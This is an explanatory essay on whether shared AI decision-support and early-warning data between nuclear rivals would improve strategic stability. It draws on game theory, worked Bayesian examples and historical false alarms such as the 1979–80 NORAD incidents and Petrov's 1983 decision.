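# Shared AI decision-support between nuclear rivals and its effect on strategic stability

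## Strategic stability and what rivals could share

Shared AI decision-support between nuclear rivals is an idea for reducing the risk of war by mistake. Two states with nuclear weapons ready for use against each other would both have access to the same sensor data on missile launches, or to the same AI software for interpreting it, so that neither would mistake an accident, a test or an exercise for an attack. Decision-support software collects, interprets or summarises information for the people who decide, but makes no decisions itself. It is shared when both rivals can use its data, software or outputs, directly or through a third party.

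Suppose a radar operator in one country sees an object rising from a rival's territory. It could be a missile, and the operator's superiors have minutes to decide. A second screen, which the rival's officers can also see, classifies the object as a space rocket. If the superiors believe the classification, the alarm ends. But they may suspect that the rival has fed the system false data, or that the developers never tested the software on this type of rocket, and then they must spend some of those minutes debating whether to trust it. Whether such a system makes nuclear war less likely depends on how often each outcome occurs, and on what the rival learns from the system on days without launches.

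In September 2026, experts from a US–China dialogue whose work feeds into official talks warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is the usual standard for judging such proposals. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines it as a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). A shared warning system might improve crisis stability by defusing a false alarm, yet weaken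 arms race stability by revealing enough about one side's forces that it decides to build more of them.

Scholars do not agree on what strategic stability means. The SIPRI definition comes from Edward Warner, through James Acton's chapter in a 2013 volume subtitled *Contending Interpretations*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) finds the idea much clearer in the abstract than in any specific case. He defines it as a situation in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power, counting intentions as well as capabilities, so that none needs to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately. This definition allows for war by choice but rules out war from haste or fear. It relies heavily on perception and does not explicitly include arms build-ups. Read literally, it would count an inaccurate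 system as stabilising for as long as the system reassured both sides. SIPRI's two-part definition is safer for judging a shared system because it includes the effect on arsenals.

Governments use the phrase even more loosely. In May 2026 US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to establish a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which describes relations between two governments in general. The South China Morning Post reported that days later Beijing and Moscow jointly warned that Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project, would seriously harm international security. That warning is closer to the scholars' meaning, since a good enough missile defence could stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike.

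Crisis stability rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of this ability can wait during a crisis, and its rival gains little by striking first. Crisis instability arises when a state lacks that confidence and its fear of being struck first gives it a reason to strike first itself. Much of second-strike capability depends on submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are hard for an attacker to find. Horowitz expects states with high confidence in their second strike to take fewer risks with AI in the nuclear domain, and thinks that states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. If he is right, the states that would gain the most from a second opinion on an alarm may also be the ones that would risk the most by revealing anything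 in exchange for it.

The alarm itself arises inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders, support their decisions and carry their orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, explains that US doctrine defines NC3 as the facilities, equipment, procedures and people through which a president exercises authority over nuclear operations, and treats the authority itself as separate. NC3 has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Chinese usage is narrower and refers mainly to software for technical command-and-control systems, according to Su and colleagues, so negotiators who agreed to discuss "NC3" might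 not be discussing the same thing. Shared decision-support would belong to the monitoring function. It would inform the people who decide but have no part in sending orders to the forces.

The part of this machinery most relevant to a shared system is early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a missile attack before it lands. Some states rely on it heavily. Under launch on warning, a state may launch after detecting an attack but before the first warheads arrive. US departments tend to prefer "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors would have to establish the attack. Su and colleagues consider that label misleading because the American missiles would still leave before any attacking warhead had exploded. Outside analysts apply both labels to Russia. The United States has claimed that China may be moving toward launch on warning, and Yang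 Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, has put his country's nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes". A false warning can do the most damage under such a posture, so an independent check on warnings would be most valuable there.

### Five forms of sharing

"Sharing" could mean at least five very different arrangements, which vary in what each side hands over and who interprets the data.

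| Form | What goes in | What comes out | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A message from the launching state: time, place and type of launch | Advance notice, or an explanation afterwards | The receiving state |
| Raw sensor data | Radar tracks and satellite detections from one side or both | The same feed on the rival's screens | Each state separately |
| Jointly staffed centre | Whatever data each side brings | A joint discussion, then reports to both capitals | Officers from both sides, in one room |
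| Common AI model | Sensor data from both sides | One classification, with a level of confidence | Software that both sides have accepted |
| Third-party model | Data from the rivals, from the third party's own sensors, or both | The same assessment to both capitals | A neutral state, international body or company |

With notification, a state announces a space launch in advance, and its rival's radar operator checks the rocket's track against the announcement. This is easy to do and reveals little, but the rival has to trust the announcement. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is a form of notification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no enforcement or verification. Its details were still unsettled in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from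 US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche found it unclear how either capital would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure.

Raw sensor data would let the operator compare the rival's track of the rocket with the home radar's. This is better evidence than a message if the receiving side has analysts who know how the foreign sensor behaves, though the two sides may still interpret the same track differently. A jointly staffed centre would also let people from both sides question each other. Washington and Moscow agreed to create one in 2000 but never put it into operation. Some rivals, however, would have too little time for liaison officers to confer. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that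 during the May 2025 conflict with India, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues cite the remark as a sign of how strong the incentive to automate may be.

A common AI model might combine both sides' feeds and return, within seconds, an assessment such as "space launch, high confidence". The two sides would then argue about the software rather than the object in the sky, including who trained it, on what data, and whether today's version is the one both approved. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, observes that an update can change what a command system does without visibly changing the hardware, and that adversaries have no shared way to audit such software.

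Giving the model to a third party keeps the software out of both rivals' control, but both must trust that party. If the third party relied only on its own satellites, neither rival would have to share any data, though either could more easily dismiss the result.

All five differ from AI that a state uses alone. A state keeps its national system's inputs and outputs to itself, so its rival can neither correct the system's mistakes nor learn from what it discloses. Two rivals could buy the same commercial model and still share nothing. Statements about human control of nuclear decisions, such as the one Xi and US President Joe Biden made in 2024, concern who decides and do not specify what information the rivals exchange. Help between partners also differs from sharing between rivals. Russian President Vladimir Putin named early warning as an area of support for China in 2019, but Baev (2026)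 sees no material sign of advanced cooperation apart from a few joint missile defence exercises.

### The two positions

Nuclear rivals judge each other's intentions on poor information, and the optimistic case is that AI could improve it. Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that when trust is low, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. Saalman (2026) summarises both in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. Horowitz adds that recognising a launch faster could give the person who has to respond more time to deliberate. These arguments concern national systems, but the same reasoning extends to shared ones. If one side gains from better information, both would gain from having the same information,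 and each would also know what the other was seeing. In the rocket example, the operator's superiors would learn that the object was harmless. They would also learn that the rival knew they had been told this and so had less reason to fear a panicked response.

Critics object first that shared data could expose a country's nuclear forces. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate mobile launchers and submarines reliably would erode confidence in retaliation and strengthen the incentive to strike pre-emptively, and a rival's sensor data could help AI find them. Critics also fear that people would trust the system too much. Under pressure, people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. An algorithm for recognising nuclear attacks would also have no large record of real attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train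 it on simulations. In a shared system, a single fault would produce the same error in both capitals at once, a common-mode failure that would look like two separate confirmations. The system would also be a target for sabotage, since an intruder or one of the rivals could corrupt the data to invent an attack or hide one. Most of these arguments were also first made about national AI.

### The position in late 2026

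Nuclear-armed states are building their own AI tools. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". A year later Daryl Kimball, who directs the US-based Arms Control Association, described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, though his *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) names no particular system. The two accounts may differ partly because Shanahan and Kimball draw the boundary of NC3 in different places. Public evidence indicates that the major nuclear powers use or plan to use AI around NC3, but not how close those tools are to a launch decision.

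The treaty framework has weakened over the same period. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, expired on 5 February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts that it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 with the pandemic, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused further disruption, so much of the practical transparency was lost before the treaty expired. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the limits but Washington declined. New START let each country know roughly how large a force it faced, which helps in judging what a strange radar picture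 could mean, though it never gave either a live feed of the other's warning sensors.

Nothing comparable has replaced it. Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points and contains nothing on AI or warning data. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

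There is no publicly known example of an AI system that nuclear rivals feed or read together. Specialists who want more cooperation have mostly proposed more limited measures. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related operations, national declarations on AI in nuclear forces, common safety standards and a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, but no joint warning system. Kimball asks for a binding commitment to human control, regular reporting and independent audits. Because governments keep their warning systems secret, the lack of a public example is weaker evidence that no shared system exists than it would be for a treaty. Without a known example, arguments for and against sharing rest for now on theory, older and simpler kinds of data exchange, and tests of software that no pair of rivals has adopted.

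## How a false alarm creates pressure to strike first

Two governments that both prefer peace may still go to war if each fears that the other is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether this could happen to people who reason correctly or only to those who panic. Much of the later worry about false alarms goes back to his answer, which is theory, not a finding about any actual crisis.

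### Reciprocal fear

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling first found that among calculating players the fear does not build up in this way. He gave each player 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. He then added a fixed chance, known to both, that a player would attack even when he should not, through irrationality or accident. With a 20% chance on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. With an 80% chance, the values are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. If the chance passes 50% for either player, both attack. While it is below 50% for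 both, guesses about the other player's guesses add no reason to attack, because each can see that the other has no good reason to do so.

The spiral returns when the players depend on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber and lead a government to retaliate against a state that has not attacked. For a given budget, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will want its officers to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that they launch by mistake. The rival is then in more danger and has reason to do the same. This can happen even if both governments are calm and rational. Schelling compared the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the sensible choice for themselves both end up worse off. In his model, two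 identical sides would do better if they agreed to have no warning systems.

They could hardly enforce such an agreement, because how readily a state would launch depends on how its leaders will read the evidence in a future emergency, and a rival cannot inspect that. Schelling thought the two sides might have to improve the equipment instead, so that it gave fewer false alarms without becoming less likely to detect an attack. The richer side might even pay to improve its rival's system. This is close to the modern case for shared decision-support, although he cautioned that some improvements could lead states to tolerate more false alarms. He also cited a 1959 paper by Arthur Lee Burns of the Australian National University when discussing warning systems that let one side see what appears on the other's radar screen, for example because they have joint custody of the systems.

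### Misperception

Schelling's players know the odds, but the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, was concerned with leaders who misjudge them. On balance, he thought that states overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too, and fail to see how threatening their precautions look. When American troops moved toward the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, since he believed its leaders understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility. Jervis added that people notice crises and new weapons more than quiet concessions.

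If both sides make these mistakes, each relies on threats to prevent war and so confirms the other's fears. Jervis called this the spiral model and associated it with the First World War. He contrasted it with a model based on the Second World War, in which an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight. Shared warning data could help with spirals, but it would not restrain a real aggressor and might make the intended victim less wary. Hostility can also grow without misperception. Japan and the United States grew steadily more hostile in the 1930s because their aims in China were incompatible.

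Jervis doubted that leaders who knew the cost of nuclear war would start one unless they believed it was inevitable. They would then be choosing between striking first and being struck first. Missiles were hard to destroy, but by the 1980s analysts had realised that command and communication systems were vulnerable, so a first strike might bring at least a marginal advantage. The belief that war is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling, because whether it is inevitable depends partly on what the two governments think. Jervis also drew on psychological experiments in which people took larger gambles to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A leader who thinks that waiting means certain destruction and that attacking offers a slim hope of escape might attack even when an ordinary calculation of the odds would favour restraint.

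Jervis did not expect this to happen. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at no more than 50%, and he seems to have meant any armed conflict, not nuclear war in particular. Leaders also tend to avoid thinking about such terrible choices, which may hold them back. Jervis saw some use in an exaggerated fear of crisis instability, because leaders who believed they could control crises would be less afraid of starting them. A shared decision-support system that reassured both governments might therefore make each somewhat bolder. Jervis's evidence comes from earlier wars, most of them between states without nuclear weapons, and from experiments with small sums of money, so applying it to a nuclear alarm is an extrapolation.

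### How much an alarm proves

Both accounts depend on how likely an attack seems before any alarm goes off. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to work out how much this matters. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

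The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm if an attack is under way divided by its probability if no attack is under way. The numbers in the example below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, which is called the likelihood ratio. In a quiet year, officers put the chance of an attack in any one period at 1 in 100,000. An alarm changes the odds from 1:99,999 to 9,900:99,999, a chance of about 9%, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. In a crisis, the officers might put the chance beforehand at 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm would raise it to about 91%.

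Suppose there is also a radar that works independently of the satellites. It misses 5% of attacks and shows nothing in 99.9% of periods without one. If the radar shows nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.999, which divides the odds of an attack by about 20. In the crisis, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 33%.

| Chance of attack beforehand | Satellite alarm | Satellite alarm, silent radar | Satellite alarm, radar agrees |
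|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 33% | more than 99.9% |

If each period is an hour, a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack means about one attack every eleven years. A realistic peacetime figure would be much lower, so a single alarm would be even less likely to signal a real attack. The multiplication assumes that satellite and radar fail for unrelated reasons, which might not be true if the same AI model processed data from both.

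A rival's data could lower the estimated odds that an attack is under way, just as the radar data can. It would lower them less if an attacker could have falsified it.

### When launching looks better than waiting

The right decision depends on both the probability of an attack and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. The following payoffs are again illustrative.

| | Rival is attacking | Rival is not attacking |
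|---|---|---|
| Launch | −80 | −60 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

If nobody strikes, the payoff is 0. Striking a rival that was not attacking has a payoff of −60 because it starts a nuclear war. If the rival is attacking, launching before its warheads land is slightly less bad than waiting, perhaps because it destroys some weapons the rival has held back.

Let p be the chance that an attack is under way. On average, launching is worth −80p − 60(1 − p), and waiting is worth −100p. Launching is better only if 20p is greater than 60(1 − p), so p must exceed 0.75. Schelling gives the same test in a footnote, where the odds of an attack must exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. Here those losses are 60 and 20, so the odds must exceed 3 to 1.

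In the crisis, the satellite alarm alone would justify launching, because it puts the probability of an attack at 91%, above the 75% threshold. The silent radar would reverse that decision. In the quiet year, the alarm would leave the probability far below the threshold. With these figures, an alarm alone justifies launching once the prior chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 3,300. If the radar is silent, the prior chance must exceed about 1 in 166. An extra source of evidence is most valuable when the prior chance is between those two figures, because there it changes what a leader ought to do.

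The threshold depends heavily on the 20 points that launching saves. If an attack could destroy a state's forces, that state would lose more by waiting, so its threshold would be lower. Someone who thinks that launching under attack would save nothing should never launch on warning, however likely an attack seems. The table also leaves out a third option, waiting a few minutes for better evidence before deciding. Officers have taken that option in every known case.

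By the autumn of 1979, the United States had recently added an option to launch under attack to its war plan. William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, argued that the country's sensors were too unreliable to establish that an attack on its land-based missiles had begun. He also expected the American missiles to hit "empty Soviet silos", according to his memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019). If he was right about the silos, launching early had less benefit than planners assumed, and the threshold for doing so should have been higher.

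### Two kinds of sensor

The American warning system has long checked for agreement between two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, an approach called dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated a series of false alarms, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor and ground radars then track the missile itself. Other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce a similar infrared signal, but a hot spot on the ground gives a radar nothing to track.

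Waiting for both satellites and radars to confirm an attack leaves a leader less time to decide. Intercontinental missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive. The satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the radars facing the Soviet Union would pick up the missiles several minutes later. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts, so a leader has the least time to spare when submarines are close to the coast.

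Hart and Goldwater also reported that officers at the command posts held 78 conferences in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate signals of a possible threat to North America. The officers held 3,703 more for routine reasons over the same eighteen months. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By October 1980 nobody had ever called the highest-level conference, which would have included the president. None of these signals came from an attack, as one would expect from the quiet-year row of the example.

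On most days, then, the system's job is to establish that no attack is under way. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes reassurance as the more important strategic role of early-warning satellites, for both Russian and American leaders. A rival could add information that no sensor can, because it knows whether it has attacked. Schelling distinguished between inspection that catches a cheat and inspection that lets an innocent party prove its innocence. During a false alarm, both sides want the truth to come out, so a state might deliberately fly its aircraft where the other's radar can see them. He thought the two sides would need to arrange such methods beforehand, because a crisis would leave them hours at most and possibly no time.

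### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test software that simulated one had got into the live warning display. Officers saw anomalies within 60 seconds and judged the attack false in less than six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter (forwarded in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. By then, fighters were taking off, and so was the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

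Other accounts are less reassuring. Brown wrote that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The headline of a later National Security Archive document collection states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the initial scepticism to low tension between the superpowers, meaning that, in the terms of the example, the officers started from a low prior chance of attack.

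Soviet data would have added little that morning because the American sensors' readings were already correct. The error arose in the computer that drove the display. If a Soviet feed had reached the command posts through the same computer, the test software might have overwritten it as well.

Moscow's need for information was perhaps greater. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Washington took almost three weeks to reply and described his message as "inaccurate and unacceptable". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the American alert or had only read about it in the press. If a future rival saw fighters and a command aircraft take off without explanation, it would have a reason to raise its own alert. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet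 foreign minister, had described such a chain of events in a statement that Schelling quotes. In it, Soviet crews mistake meteors for missiles and send bombers towards the United States, and when the two air fleets notice each other over the Arctic, each concludes that an attack has begun.

The alarms of the following summer came from a faulty circuit. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros for the number of incoming missiles, and the circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence. On 28 May false numbers appeared for six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and soon after 200. Within two minutes the command had sent crews to start their aircraft's engines. The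 Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers saw that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts, and that the sensors had detected nothing, but the alert still lasted about half an hour. The false numbers returned on 6 June, even though technicians had installed a program to stop them.

Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Finding the source and standing everyone down took longer, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Russian assurances would not have identified the broken chip, but they might have shortened the half hour if officers who already had too many conflicting numbers could absorb another source. The senators wondered how the same people would have coped if a real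 attack had followed the false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would cause someone to ignore a real one.

A rival's data would have been more useful on 15 March 1980. A Soviet submarine near the Kuril Islands launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the area that one of them might hit looked unusual enough for the Americans to convene a threat assessment conference. These missiles were real and the sensors were working, but only the Soviet side knew the purpose of the launch. If the Soviet navy had given notice of the time, place and number of launches, the Americans would have known it was an exercise, without needing AI or a live feed.

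### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He had no confirmation from ground radar, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with the five missiles on his screen. In the usual account, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz calls the incident the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war, and says that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine.

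His reasoning fits Bayes' rule. A real first strike is much less likely to produce an alarm showing five missiles than one showing hundreds, so the five-missile alarm has a low likelihood ratio. But the prior chance of attack was higher than in 1979. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. American data showing that every missile was still in its silo would have been useful if it had arrived within a few minutes, though Soviet commanders would have had little reason to believe it that month. Of the four cases, this is the one where a rival's data could have helped most and would have been hardest to trust.

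The false alarm of 25 January 1995 was set off by a real rocket, which scientists had launched from Norway's Andøya range to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a missile from an American submarine. By the standard account, the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on for the first time in an actual alert. The alarm ended minutes later, when radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

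Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice got lost between Russian offices and never reached the radar crew. A shared system that put launch notices directly on the operators' screens could have prevented the alarm, but so could a more reliable way of passing notices between those offices.

### Have people exaggerated the danger?

Some scholars think none of this came close to war. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had failed but the people had judged correctly, and that the United States was in no way close to unleashing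 a nuclear war.

Others attribute the same record to good luck. Benoît Pelopidas supports this view in *Too Close for Comfort* with declassified documents and interviews. Auditors from the GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the command system had deeper faults.

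Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, told a story in his memoirs that is especially hard to reconcile with the calm official version. He wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because PBS puts the start of the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details may have changed. If the story is broadly right, officers at the command posts had good reason to think the attack was false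 while Brzezinski, who was about to advise the president, still believed it was real.

Careful behaviour and luck are difficult to tell apart in such cases. In November 1962 British intelligence received two telephone calls a minute apart, each with three short breaths. It had arranged this signal with Oleg Penkovsky, its agent in Moscow, as a warning of imminent Soviet attack, but Penkovsky was already under arrest. The officer who took the calls, Gervase Cowell, decided not to pass the warning on, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016). His decision can be read as evidence of good judgement among people in such jobs or of how much depended on one man's judgement.

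The sceptics are probably right about the 1979 and 1980 alarms. The sensors contradicted the screens within minutes, and the precautions stopped well short of a launch. But those alarms came when almost nobody expected an attack, so even a very good warning system should have left officers doubtful. They are much weaker evidence of how officers would respond to the same fault in a severe crisis, when the prior chance of attack would be many times higher. Only Petrov's case comes near those conditions, and a single case cannot establish how often someone in his position would judge the alarm correctly. If the sceptics are right about crises too, a shared system would prevent few wars, and even a modest risk of exposing either side's forces could outweigh the benefit.

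## When a rival's information can be believed

Suppose that in the crisis described earlier, a government whose satellites have detected an apparent attack telephones its rival, which replies that it has launched nothing. Before the call, the alarm had put the chance of an attack at 91%. The rival would be about equally likely to give this reply whether or not it had launched missiles, so the reply's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the chance of an attack stays at about 91%. Shared data is better evidence than the reply only if an attacker would find the data harder to fake than a denial.

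### Why states mislead each other

War harms both sides, so there should be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that rational leaders sometimes fail to find it partly because each state has private information about its forces, plans and willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because disclosure would make its forces vulnerable or reduce the chances of a successful first strike. The motives for hiding matter more for warning data, since a state planning an attack wants to look harmless.

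In Fearon's model, one state can seize part of what is in dispute, and a second state can accept the loss or fight. Fearon also considers a version in which the second state first announces which interests it would fight for. If the first state believed the announcement, the second state would say whatever led to the smallest seizure, whether or not it was resolute. The first state therefore learns nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without one.

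A rival may doubt true statements as much as false ones. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians believed. Saying so would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A nuclear state would face a similar choice if it could end a false alarm by revealing where its submarines were.

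Some statements carry information even when lying brings no direct penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a post beyond her abilities. She has no reason to lie about her abilities, so the employer can believe her. If the harder job paid more and she wanted it whether or not she was able to do it, the employer could not rely on her word. Their test is whether the speaker wants a statement believed only when it is true. A denial of attack fails this test because a state planning a surprise attack also wants its denial believed. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is more hopeful about talk between adversaries. In his model, a threatened state has more options than backing down or standing firm, and such talk can then change beliefs about intentions. One reason may be that a threat prompts the other side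 to prepare, which discourages bluffing. A surprise attacker wants to avoid prompting those preparations, so the result gives little reason to believe a denial.

Fearon also argues that two sets of analysts with identical information may honestly reach different conclusions because the problem is too complex for them. Raw data would not settle such a dispute, but a shared AI model might, if both sides already trusted its inputs.

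### A feed that an attacker might falsify

The earlier example can show how much a suspect feed is worth. Suppose the rival shares a feed that, when honest, performs like the radar in that example: it misses 5% of attacks and shows nothing in 99.9% of periods without one. Let f be the chance that an attacker would falsify the feed so that it showed nothing. Then:

likelihood ratio of a silent feed = (f + (1 − f) × 0.05) ÷ 0.999

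The numerator is the probability that the feed is silent during an attack, either because the attacker has falsified it or because the attacker has left it alone and it has missed the missiles. If f is 0.5, the ratio is 0.525 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.53. The satellite alarm had put the odds of an attack at about 9.9 to 1, and the silent feed lowers them to about 5.2 to 1.

| Chance that an attacker would falsify the feed | Likelihood ratio of a silent feed | Chance of attack after the alarm and a silent feed |
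|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 59% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 84% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 91% |

A silent feed would lower the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack below the earlier example's 75% threshold for launching only if the leader put f, the chance that an attacker would falsify the feed, below about 27%. If an attacker would falsify the feed half the time, its silence would lower the estimate but not change the decision. If every attacker would falsify it, the feed would be no better than the telephone call.

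f is the chance that the rival falsifies the feed given that it has already decided on a nuclear attack, so it does not measure the rival's general honesty. A government that has decided to attack will hardly hesitate to tamper with a data link. Better relations may make an attack less likely, but f depends mostly on how hard the feed is to falsify.

### Making data harder to fake

Fearon argues that a state can make its announcements credible by taking steps that a less resolved state might not want to take, such as mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. These steps show that a state is willing to fight, and they can themselves raise the risk of war. During a false alarm, a state needs to show that it does not intend to attack, so it needs a signal that would put an attacker at a disadvantage but be easy for any other state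 to send. Keeping bombers on the ground in view of the rival's satellites might qualify, although a state that feared losing its bombers would be reluctant to do this even if it had no plan to attack.

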